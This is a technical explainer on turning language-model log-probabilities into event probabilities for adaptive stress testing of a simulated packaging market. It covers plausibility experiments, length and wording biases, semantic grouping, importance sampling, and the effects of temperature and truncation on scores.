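In most of the pairs so far, the plausible sentence also contains the more expected words. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two influences. They gave base models (35 by their count, though their results list 40) sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" with one of five last words. "Doctor" is typical, "patient" and "guest" are possible but atypical, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible because neither can discover anything. "Patient" and "medication" are closely related in meaning to cures and diseases, while "guest" and "stamp" are unrelated to them. Each comparison used 154 pairs in English or 57 in Mandarin. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the models in English.

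| Possible word | Impossible word | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Unrelated | doctor, stamp | 0.955–1.000 |
| Typical | Related | doctor, medication | 0.858–0.981 |
| Atypical, related | Unrelated | patient, stamp | 0.871–0.987 |
| Atypical, related | Related | patient, medication | 0.690–0.794 |
| Atypical, unrelated | Unrelated | guest, stamp | 0.684–0.845 |
| Atypical, unrelated | Related | guest, medication | 0.168–0.426 |

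Every model scored below 0.5 in the last row, so each usually gave a higher probability to an impossible but related ending (a parking ticket "by the brake") than to a possible but unrelated one ("by the explorer"). In Mandarin, the corresponding scores ran from 0.224 to 0.500. Noise alone would give scores near 0.5, so scores this low mean that relatedness affected the probabilities more than possibility did.

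Larger models were no better at this. In the Pythia family, whose models share training data but differ in size, the smallest model (14 million parameters) scored 0.297 on the hardest comparison and the largest (12 billion) scored 0.290. The largest was perfect at telling doctors from stamps. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.168, well below the 0.413 of its predecessor, Gemma 7B. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how today's largest models would do.

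The study covers only one kind of impossible event, in which an object does something only a person or animal can do. A simulator could catch some of these cases by checking who or what performs each action. The effect of related words is harder to screen out because it also changes the scores of possible events. In the packaging market, a disturbance about cardboard, pallets and invoices could score higher than an equally frequent one about a burst water pipe because the prompt is full of packaging vocabulary.

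### Why the findings are compatible

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) appears to show that likelier text describes likelier events. The researchers wrote 70 phrases with four kinds of ending. For "chilling a drink using", the endings were "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) and "yesterday" (inconceivable, because it makes no sense in any imaginable world). In five models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, the average log-probability per token fell at every step from probable to inconceivable. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for how common each ending was. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which words occur together.

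The models in Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Shades of Zero* gave improbable events higher probability than impossible ones on average, while those in Michaelov and colleagues often did the reverse. The results differ because Michaelov and colleagues deliberately paired impossible words that were related to the context with possible words that were not, and *Shades of Zero* did not. The pairs in Kauf and colleagues are easier still, because the plausible event is always a typical one.

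A simple model of the score reproduces this pattern. Let $D$ be the log-probability of the more plausible text minus that of the less plausible one, and suppose that

$$D = \delta + \rho + \varepsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the effect of plausibility, $\rho$ is the effect of relatedness, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, such as word frequency. If $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model ranks a share $\Phi\big((\delta+\rho)/\sigma\big)$ of pairs correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numbers here are invented, with $\sigma$ set to 3 nats.

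| Pair | $\delta$ | $\rho$ | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and impossible, equally related | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Typical and impossible, impossible word more related | 5 | −2 | 84% |
| Atypical and impossible, equally related | 1 | 0 | 63% |
| Atypical and impossible, impossible word more related | 1 | −2 | 37% |

Relatedness is equally strong in the second and fourth rows, but it has little effect when the gap in plausibility is wide and reverses the order when the gap is narrow. A regression by Michaelov and colleagues supports this account. Relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected accuracy with the other two held constant.

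Adaptive stress testing deals mainly with the lower half of this table. Typical disturbances seldom make a reasonably well-built system fail, so the failures the search must rank are mostly atypical events, and a generating model may add some impossible ones. The high scores for telling typical events from atypical ones are therefore weak evidence of how well the final ranking will work. Searching for the highest score adds to the problem by favouring texts for which $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ happen to be large.

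### The right order with the wrong distances

The search needs roughly correct ratios as well as the right order, and *Shades of Zero* allows a rough comparison. Fifty people rated how likely each event was on a slider coded from 0 to 100. The table shows their average ratings alongside, for Llama 3 70B, the largest model, the estimated fall in log-probability per token from each category to the next.

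| Category | Average human rating | Fall from the category above, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 92.2 | |
| Improbable | 45.6 | 1.16 |
| Impossible | 5.0 | 1.40 |
| Inconceivable | 4.2 | 1.30 |

The model's three steps are almost equal, while the human ratings halve, then fall by a factor of nine, then hardly move. Neither column gives the true ratios between the events' probabilities. The human ratings are positions on a slider, and a person may put a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-million event at the same point near the left end. People also disagree about where the categories begin. In a separate experiment with 149 participants, only 55 per cent of answers classed the improbable events as improbable, and 36 per cent called them probable.

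The step from improbable to impossible matters most for a search. An impossible event has zero probability, so its log-probability should be minus infinity, and no bonus for failure could make up for it. In the model, moving from an improbable ending to an impossible one lowers the log-probability by about 1.4 nats per token, or 2.8 nats for a two-token ending. Adding one ordinary word lowers it by about the same amount, since the tokens of "The invoice is overdue" each lower it by 2.66 nats on average. A search could therefore include an impossible event and recover the loss by leaving out a word elsewhere.

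In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used log-probabilities from Gemma 2 9B to predict what share of people would call an event possible. They compared these predictions with others based on the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a sentence.

| "Someone is about to stay awake for" | People | From log-probability | From activations |
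|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 5 days | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

"Five hours", "five days" and "five years" are all common phrases, so a sentence's probability changes little when one replaces another. A delivery notice that reports a delay of five years may therefore score about as well as one that reports a delay of five days.

To get the predictions in the last column, Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as a probable event and an impossible one. They recorded the activations at each sentence's final full stop, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences across pairs. The result is a direction in activation space, and a sentence's position along it indicates how possible the event is. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, such directions separated the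 categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did. They also worked on pairs like the brake and the explorer, for which the probabilities were misleading. So the models contain information about possibility that their probabilities don't reflect. A tester with access to the weights could use such a direction to discard impossible disturbances before scoring the rest, but it would not give the probabilities of those that remain.

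A search may also have to choose between unrelated texts, such as a late-delivery notice and a false invoice. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, examined the equivalent problem for grammar with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Differences in probability within minimal pairs agreed with people's judgements. Across unpaired sentences, however, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily, because a sentence's probability also depends on what it is about. This suggests that accuracy on minimal pairs, which hold the subject matter fixed, will overstate how well log-probabilities rank unrelated disturbances.

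### How context changes the score

In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used 100 short scenarios to test whether log-probabilities change with context, as a disturbance model's must change with the state. In one scenario, the target sentence is "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." It makes sense after a sentence saying that the girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween, but not after one saying that Anna was a very cute child. The key word in the target sentence, here "beak", was more probable in the right context in 90 to 99 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. For the whole sentence, the figure was 76 to 84 per cent.

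The later words caused the drop. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is easy to predict in either context, and sometimes it was more probable in the wrong one. The penalty for an unlikely event thus falls on the word that introduces it, and later words can cancel part of it. For example, a message that states an absurd price, followed by three sentences of explanation, would be penalized for the absurdity only once. A tester comparing versions of a disturbance that differ in a single event may want to check the log-probability of the words that name the event as well as the total.

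The canary sentence specifies exactly what to expect. Many simulation states are less specific, and results are weaker for contexts of that kind. Liu, Oh and Demberg used contexts that only suggest something unusual, such as a remark that Mary is a surprising person. These raised the probability of odd events, such as Mary digging with a fork, in 77 to 85 per cent of cases. When the context instead said that the speaker was recounting a dream, odd events became more probable in only 38 to 67 per cent of cases. In the experiment by Kauf and colleagues, a helpful context had raised the probability in at least 92 per cent of cases.

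Liu, Oh and Demberg tested nine language models on text that presents a character, Mary, as surprising. On average, none of the models assigned a higher probability to Mary digging with a fork than with a shovel, although human readers tend to find the fork easier to process in that context. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 also rated the unusual event as more expected when asked, provided that the context was explicit.

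For a disturbance model, though, the log-probabilities may have the right order. Someone who behaves surprisingly might use a fork, a saucepan, a tennis racket or a hundred other things, which together can be more probable than a shovel even if each is less probable on its own. The search scores particular disturbances, so it needs the probability of the fork rather than a rating of how well the fork fits the story. In the packaging market, a jump in the price of cardboard makes an unusual event likely that morning, but it does not make every unusual message likely. If the tester knows that the jump tends to make sellers withdraw their quotes, the scoring prompt should include the jump itself and not just describe the market as turbulent.

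### Testing the model on the packaging market

Results on sentences about nannies and canaries are a weak guide to how a model will score messages about packaging. A tester can write minimal pairs about the market and use company records, where they exist, to decide which event is more frequent. Each of these invented pairs targets one of the errors found in the experiments.

| Error | More plausible | Less plausible |
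|---|---|---|
| Reversed roles | The seller sent the buyer an invoice. | The buyer sent the seller an invoice. |
| Related words | The receptionist approved the invoice. | The purchase order approved the invoice. |
| Quantities | The delivery will be five days late. | The delivery will be five years late. |
| Missing state | "I have already paid", after an invoice | "I have already paid", before any invoice |

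The tester should report accuracy separately for each type of pair. Llama 3.1 8B averages 0.81 over the six comparisons of possible and impossible words by Michaelov and colleagues, but scores 0.31 on the hardest. Each type also needs enough pairs. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, so 50 pairs with an accuracy of 0.8 give a standard error of 0.057. With that error, the tester can distinguish the model from guessing but not from another model that scores 0.75.

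The search relies on the likelihoods of long message threads, which single sentences cannot fully test. The longest texts in these experiments are a few sentences or a brief exchange, and none includes a message that depends on how several other agents have replied. In the packaging market, a sequence of disturbances may run to dozens of messages, with six buyers reacting to each. The tester can cover such sequences by comparing pairs of whole threads. For example, four sellers might withdraw their quotes on the same morning after a price jump in one thread, and on four unconnected mornings in the other. If the quote records show that sellers usually withdraw together, the first thread should have the higher log-probability.

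## Computing a score: length, wording and level of detail

A tester who trusts the model's ranking still has to turn each text's token probabilities into one number. The stress-testing objective requires the summed log-probability, which measures how likely the exact text is, but the tester usually wants to know the probability of the event the text describes. How far these two probabilities differ depends on the text's length, the number of other ways to word it, and how much detail it contains.

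### Length

In an invented example, one message has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −2.0, and another has 40 tokens with an average of −1.2. The sums are −20 and −48, so the short message is more than a trillion times as likely as the long one, although the long message ranks first by per-token average.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, observed both biases in language models that recommend products by generating their titles. They split the products into five groups by title length, so that each group should have received an equal share of the recommendations. The models recommended too many products with short titles when they used summed scores, and too many with long titles when the scores were divided by length. Long titles contain more tokens that are nearly certain once the title has begun, which raises their average score.

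Other text shows a similar pattern. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the average log-probability rises by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared the singular and plural forms of verbs whose singular takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher average log-probability, so dividing by length overcorrected.

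The average also no longer corresponds to a probability. The exponential of −1.2 is 0.30, so four different messages with that score would have "probabilities" that add up to 1.2. The total depends on how the text is divided among time steps. As a single message, the 40 tokens add −1.2 to the reward. As four messages of 10 tokens with the same average, they add −4.8, whereas the summed score is −48 either way. Adding a 20-token disclaimer at −0.1 per token would raise the short message's average from −2.0 to −0.73, even though the longer text is less probable. A search that uses a per-token average, as *ASTPrompter* does in its reward, can therefore increase its reward by adding boilerplate.

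The probability of a complete text includes the probability that it ends where it does, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains. Without that factor, the product of the token probabilities is the probability that a text begins with those tokens. The score of −10.64 for "The invoice is overdue" therefore covers every message that starts with those four words. If the model gives the end-of-message marker a probability of 0.05 at that point, the complete message scores −13.64.

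A string can also be split into tokens in several ways, and its full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these splits. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum exactly is intractable in general, but finds that the standard split accounts for practically all of it in the cases tested. A tester can therefore usually ignore the other splits.

### Wording

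Most events have many possible descriptions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning $e$ as the sum over all the texts that express it:

$$P(e \mid c) = \sum_{w \in e} P(w \mid c).$$

If a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" 50 per cent of the time and "It's Paris" 40 per cent of the time, its total probability for the answer Paris is 0.9.

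Suppose sellers can report a late delivery in 1,000 ways, each with probability $10^{-9}$, while an outage of the ordering system always triggers the same automatic message, with probability $10^{-8}$. The late delivery is 100 times as likely as the outage, because the probabilities of its 1,000 wordings add up to $10^{-6}$. Comparing the outage message with only one of those wordings would make the outage look ten times as likely as the late delivery.

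This also explains much of the length bias. As with the seller's late-delivery notice, a text's probability is the probability of the event times the probability of the wording given the event. The wording lowers the log-probability, and does so more in longer messages because they involve more choices. Suppose it accounts for $h$ nats per token in both of the earlier messages. Adding this back gives event scores of $-20 + 10h$ for the short message and $-48 + 40h$ for the long one. The long message's event is likelier if $h$ is above 0.93, and the short message's event is likelier if $h$ is below that. Comparing the messages' summed or average log-probabilities can't show which event is likelier, because neither measure accounts for $h$.

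Scoring a single paraphrase does not remove the problem. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give two paraphrases similar probabilities, since they rarely mean exactly the same thing and one often gives more detail than the other.

### Detail

A seller could write "Your order will be late" or "Order 4821 from Kestrel Packaging will be late". The added details lower the second message's score without making the event any rarer. If there are 10,000 equally likely order numbers and eight equally likely sellers, the two details lower the score by 11.3 nats even with a perfect model.

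*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller case of this in GPT-3. The model assigned a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, and about −20 to "it was 3:30AM". The first was therefore 55 times as likely, although both are good explanations.

Some details matter to the test. If a buyer can pay invoices below £5,000 without approval, a false invoice for £4,900 is a different disturbance from one for £5,100. Before the search starts, the tester should therefore list the event classes, such as "false invoice below the approval limit", so that every disturbance belongs to exactly one. Details that don't affect the class then count as wording.

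### Scoring only the slots of a template

The cheapest repair is to fix the wording. The tester writes a template such as "The delivery will be [number] days late", lists the allowed fillers $V$, and scores only the filler:

$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{P(v \mid c)}{\sum_{v' \in V} P(v' \mid c)},$$

where $c$ contains the state and the template up to the slot. Suppose the model gives the fillers 2, 3, 5 and 20 raw probabilities of 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. These add up to 0.40, so dividing by the total gives 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The scored text should include the next fixed word, "days", because "2" is also the beginning of "20".

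The remaining 0.60 belongs to fillers that are not on the list. It is worth recording because such a large share suggests that the list or the template fits the situation badly. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, keeps this leftover as a separate category and accepts an estimate only if the listed responses cover enough of the total. Dixon also groups phrases that mean the same thing and adds their probabilities. In one illustration, a prompt gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the urgent category totals 0.60 under both prompts.

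In experiments with two models, Dixon found that such grouped probabilities were largely stable under paraphrase but still changed with the order of the evidence. They also needed correcting against known cases before they could serve as probabilities of real conditions. Some commercial services return only the most likely tokens at each position. If a filler is missing from that list, its probability is unknown, and the tester should not set it to zero.

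Each filler takes one short scoring run. Three slots with ten fillers each need 30 runs if the slots are independent, and 1,110 if each depends on the ones before it. The tester then multiplies the filler's probability by the rate of the event. If one order in 200 is late and the filler for a five-day delay has a probability of 0.15, the five-day delay has a probability of $0.005 \times 0.15 = 0.00075$. The main drawback is that the search can find only failures for which someone has written a template.

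### Sampling messages and counting meanings

If the disturbances must stay as free text, the tester can estimate the sum over wordings by sampling. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities in each group. They put two answers in the same group if a smaller model, trained to recognise implication, classified each as implying the other in the context of the question. On 300 hand-labelled cases, this test was right 92.7 per cent of the time for one set of questions and 95.5 per cent for another. They used the groups to compute semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread across meanings.

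A stress test needs the group probabilities themselves. Adding up the likelihoods of the sampled texts underestimates them, because most wordings of a long message are never sampled. Counting the sampled messages in each group avoids this problem. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant called discrete semantic entropy, which uses the frequency of each group. If 30 of 10,000 messages sampled under the scoring prompt report a late delivery, the estimate is 0.003, however long or detailed the messages are. The sampling temperature has to be 1 so that the model's distribution is unchanged.

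Estimating the probability of a rare event by counting takes many samples. The relative standard error of a probability $p$ estimated from $N$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about $100/p$ samples, which is 33,000 when $p = 0.003$ and 100 million when $p = 10^{-6}$.

Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester asks a generating model for messages about the rare event, and corrects for having asked:

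$$P(e \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{w \in e\}\,\frac{P(w \mid c)}{q(w)}\right],$$

where $q(w)$ is the probability that the generating model writes $w$. In the late-delivery example, suppose it picks evenly among the 1,000 wordings. Each then has $q(w) = 10^{-3}$, and every sample gives $10^{-9}/10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$, the correct answer. Real ratios can differ by many nats, so a few samples may dominate the average, and any wording that the generating model cannot produce is missing from it.

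In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used importance sampling on a related problem, estimating how often random inputs lead a small model to a rare output. Importance sampling did better than plain sampling and extrapolation from the model's internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for full-length outputs that steers a model's activations to make harmful completions common, then reweights them to estimate their natural rate.

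The grouping can also go wrong. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct answers about mammals that the implication test separated because one added "like humans and dogs", so differences in detail can still affect the grouping. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human's. Three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

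Researchers have since tried other ways of grouping answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups them by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and still produces a probability for each group. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a method that uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups. This method is better at handling answers that are related but not equivalent, but it produces one uncertainty figure for the whole sample, which a search cannot use to score a particular disturbance.

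The procedure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) suits a stress test better. They had a strong language model reduce each sampled answer to a short standard form, and used the share of samples with each form as its probability. A tester can similarly have a model assign each sampled message to one of the event classes, ignoring order numbers but taking into account whether an invoice is below the approval limit. For base models answering questions, Nakkiran and colleagues found that these shares agreed well with how often the answers were correct. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the shares match how often deliveries are late.

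### Subtracting the score under a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues use "surface form competition" for the way in which different wordings of one idea divide a limited amount of probability. One of their test questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which is not among the options. To correct for this, they subtract the answer's log-probability under a neutral prompt $c_0$:

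$$\log P(w \mid c) - \log P(w \mid c_0).$$

In the example of the bar that closed, $c_0$ is the word "because". The subtraction takes one extra scoring run per text. The table shows its effect on the accuracy (in per cent) of the largest GPT-3 model on four of the 16 multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Sum | Per-token average | Neutral score subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
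| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Subtraction was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16. It did badly on HellaSwag, where many wrong answers are strange even without the question, so a text's probability without the question is useful. Later results are less favourable. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) that such corrections can be ineffective or harmful for some models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues compared scoring methods in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) by how clearly they separated a model's results from chance. Subtraction won 66 per cent of these comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but only 17 per cent for three models with 7 to 9 billion.

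A stress test has a more basic problem with it. If the state affects whether the event happens but not how people word it, the wording terms cancel and the difference equals

$$\log \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid c_0)}.$$

The subtracted score is the amount by which the current state raises the event's log-probability. The subtraction removes the effect of wording, but it also removes the event's ordinary frequency. For example, if a transport strike raises the score of a late-delivery notice by 2 nats and a heatwave raises that of a warehouse fire by 3, the subtracted score ranks the fire first. But if 1 order in 200 is normally late and a fire normally happens on 1 day in 100,000, the probabilities become about 0.037 and 0.0002, so the late delivery is roughly 180 times as likely.

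Multiplying the ratio by the ordinary frequency, as in that calculation, turns it back into a probability. This may be the best use of the method, with company records supplying the frequency and the language model supplying only the adjustment for the current state.

### Comparing minimal pairs

The minimal pairs used to test whether a model's probabilities track plausibility can also be used to score events. The effect of the shared wording roughly cancels, so the difference in log-probability between the two descriptions estimates the log of the ratio of the events' probabilities.

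For example, suppose "Two sellers withdrew their quotes this morning" scores −24.0 and "Four sellers withdrew their quotes this morning" scores −26.3. The first event is about ten times as likely as the second. If the quote records show that two sellers withdraw on one morning in 50, the estimate for four is one in 500. Without such a record, the scores give only the ratio of the two probabilities.

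Scoring the pairs takes little compute, but someone has to rewrite the disturbances in a shared form, and a false invoice and a late delivery have no natural one. A chain of intermediate pairs could connect them, but the errors accumulate. If each comparison is off by about one nat, independently of the others, a chain of nine comparisons is off by about three nats, or a factor of about 20 in relative likelihood.

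### Adding scores across time steps

The scores can be multiplied across time steps only if the probabilities of all the event classes add up to one in each state. One class must be that nothing unusual happens. A quiet step with a probability of 0.95 lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.05 nats, while a late delivery with a probability of 0.005 lowers it by 5.3. If the summed score of a 40-token notice were used instead, the same delivery might lower it by 48, mostly because of the notice's wording. The search would then favour failures that involve few, short messages, even if they depend on much rarer events.

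| Method | What it gives | Usable as a probability at each step? |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Probability of one exact text | Yes, but for the text and not the event |
| Per-token average | Ranking | No |
| Template slots | Probability of a filler, given the event | Yes, once multiplied by the event's rate |
| Counting meanings | Probability of an event class | Yes |
| Subtracting a neutral score | Change from the ordinary frequency | Only with a known ordinary frequency |
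| Minimal pairs | Ratio between two events | Only if one event's frequency is known |

Using a ranking score in the reward can change which sequences the search favors. Subtracted scores are often positive, and Qian and colleagues note that their exponentials can exceed one. Three disturbances at +2 nats each would add 6 to the reward, so the search would favor sequences with more disturbances, even though each one should make the sequence less likely.

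Even a correct event probability can overstate a failure's likelihood, because the system may fail only for certain wordings. Suppose a false invoice has 1,000 equally likely wordings, and 20 of them lead a buyer to pay for goods it never ordered. The probability of that failure is then 2 per cent of the probability of the event class. The tester can estimate this share by replaying the failure with new wordings from the same class, then add the logarithm of the share to the score.

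## Setting the temperature for generating and for scoring

A tester who uses language models to generate disturbances and to score them has to choose a temperature for each step, whether or not the same model does both. A temperature that produces varied disturbances can distort the scores if it is also used for scoring, and can even reverse the ranking of two disturbances.

### From one token to a whole text

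Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The temperature $T$ divides these logits before the model turns them into probabilities:

$$P_T(v \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{P(v \mid c)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u \mid c)^{1/T}},$$

where $c$ is the text so far and $P$ is the model's distribution at $T = 1$. In an invented example, the seller's agent begins its answer to an order with one of three words.

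| First word | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0.990 | 0.90 | 0.703 |
| Delayed | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.222 |
| Cancelled | 0.00012 | 0.01 | 0.074 |

The temperature affects the ratios between the words' probabilities, but not the order of the words from most to least likely. "Confirmed" is 90 times as likely as "Cancelled" at $T = 1$, 8,100 times at $T = 0.5$ and about 9 times at $T = 2$.

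Whole texts do not always keep their order. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* shows why in a short derivation, which multiplies the token probabilities together:

$$P_T(w \mid c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)^{1/T}}{\prod_i Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_u P(u \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})^{1/T}.$$

The numerator alone would keep texts in the same order, but each normaliser $Z_i$ depends on the preceding words, so different texts have different denominators. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the product of the normalisers is the same for every text, which is almost never true.

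Suppose a message can open in two ways, A and B, and each opening has one best continuation (the numbers are invented).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Best continuation | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Other continuations | 50, at 0.01 each | 1, at 0.2 |
| Opening with best continuation, $T = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| The same, $T = 0.5$ on each token | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| The same, $T = 2$ on each token | 0.07 | 0.30 |
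| The same, whole text raised to the power 2 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

B is slightly more likely than A at $T = 1$, but A is more than twice as likely as B at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0.5$, the normaliser is $0.5^2 + 50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.255$ after A and $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ after B. Lowering the temperature moves probability from unlikely continuations to the most likely one. After A, half the probability at $T = 1$ is spread over 50 unlikely continuations, so the most likely one gains far more than after B.

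A scoring model at a low temperature therefore assigns too much probability to messages with many open choices, such as a free-form complaint, relative to messages that follow a fixed pattern, such as a standard delivery notice. A high temperature has the opposite effect. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls per-token temperature "myopic" and notes that sampling with it may not produce the most likely text even as $T$ approaches zero. In the example, it would always produce A's best text, although B's best text is more probable.

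### Tempering the whole text

The last row of the table raises the probability of each complete text to the power $1/T$ and divides by the same total for every text, so B stays ahead. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call the result the power distribution and use it to get better reasoning out of base models. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent at a low temperature and 74.8 per cent with power sampling.

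Sampling from the power distribution takes a lot of computation because its normalizing constant is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid computing this sum by repeatedly rewriting a text from a random position onwards, then accepting or rejecting the new version according to its likelihood. In their experiments, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes an approximation that needs less computation.

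A tester who only wants scores needs no such sampler, since tempering a whole text just multiplies its log-probability by $1/T$. This changes how much likelihood the search will give up to reach a failure, but not which failure is most likely. In the earlier example, a safe run scores −0.32 for its steps and −5 for its miss distance, and a failing run scores −6.91 plus the bonus. With a bonus of 5, the failing run scores higher at $T = 1$, with −1.91 against −5.32. At $T = 0.5$ the step scores double, and the safe run scores higher, with −5.63 against −8.82. Raising the bonus to 10 and doubling the weight on miss distance would put the failing run ahead again, so the tester may as well leave the log-probabilities alone and adjust the bonus.

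The multiplication has to apply to the whole sequence of disturbances, without renormalising at each time step. Otherwise, the normaliser would depend on the simulation's state, and sequences could swap ranks, as A and B did.

Whole-text tempering also preserves the ranking of exact texts but can change the ranking of the events they describe. In the earlier example, a late delivery with 1,000 wordings of probability $10^{-9}$ each was 100 times as likely as an outage with a single message of probability $10^{-8}$. If a generating model samples from the power distribution with an exponent of 4, the value that worked best for Karan and Du, the late delivery's wordings have a combined weight of $1{,}000 \times 10^{-36} = 10^{-33}$. The outage has a weight of $10^{-32}$, so it turns up ten times as often. A tester who wants to temper events should first add up the probabilities of each event's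 wordings.

### Truncation

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Every excluded token has a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity.

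If truncation excludes even one token of a message, it rules out the whole message. A truncated generating model will never propose the message, and a truncated scoring model will give it a score that no bonus for failure can offset. The search can therefore never return a failure caused by that message, however often the failure would happen in use.

Truncation can also rule out ordinary messages. Suppose top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ excludes, on average, 3 per cent of the probability at each position. A 40-token message sampled from the same model without truncation has a probability of about $0.97^{40}$, or 0.30, of containing no excluded tokens. The truncated model would assign zero probability to the other 70 per cent or so of these messages. The share would probably be higher for real customers' messages, which contain typos and odd phrasing.

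Truncation can also reorder the remaining texts, because the rescaling depends on the prefix. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) distinguishes rescaling at each token from rescaling over whole texts. In the example of A and B, top-k sampling with $k = 2$ keeps only 0.51 of the probability after A, which raises A's best continuation from 0.5 to 0.98, but keeps all of the probability after B. The probability of A's text therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.59, while that of B's text stays at 0.32.

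### Text that stands for people or events

When the language model stands in for people or for events in the world, as with the false invoice and the withdrawn quotes, the tester should score at $T = 1$ without truncation. Training on text fits the distribution at $T = 1$ to what people write, and no other temperature has a similar justification in advance. Later training can make this fit worse, and a tester who has observed frequencies can choose a different temperature to correct the calibration. Without such data, the tester can't check whether a different temperature improves it.

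A common reason for raising the temperature is that simulated people give answers that are too alike. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to repeat a human experiment in operations management and found that higher temperatures spread out the models' clustered answers, bringing them closer to the human distribution. However, the comparison left out runs that produced no usable data after three attempts.

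Elsewhere, temperature made little difference. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 for simulated respondents from Chile, Mexico and the United States and found minimal practical effect on the answers. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the averages and spread of the answers hardly changed across three temperatures, although individual respondents' answers changed more.

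*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) offers an explanation for results like these. Temperature can only spread out the model's existing distribution, so if nearly all the probability is on one answer, repeated sampling will keep returning it. Sampling one model many times also differs from asking many people, because people vary in how they understand a question.

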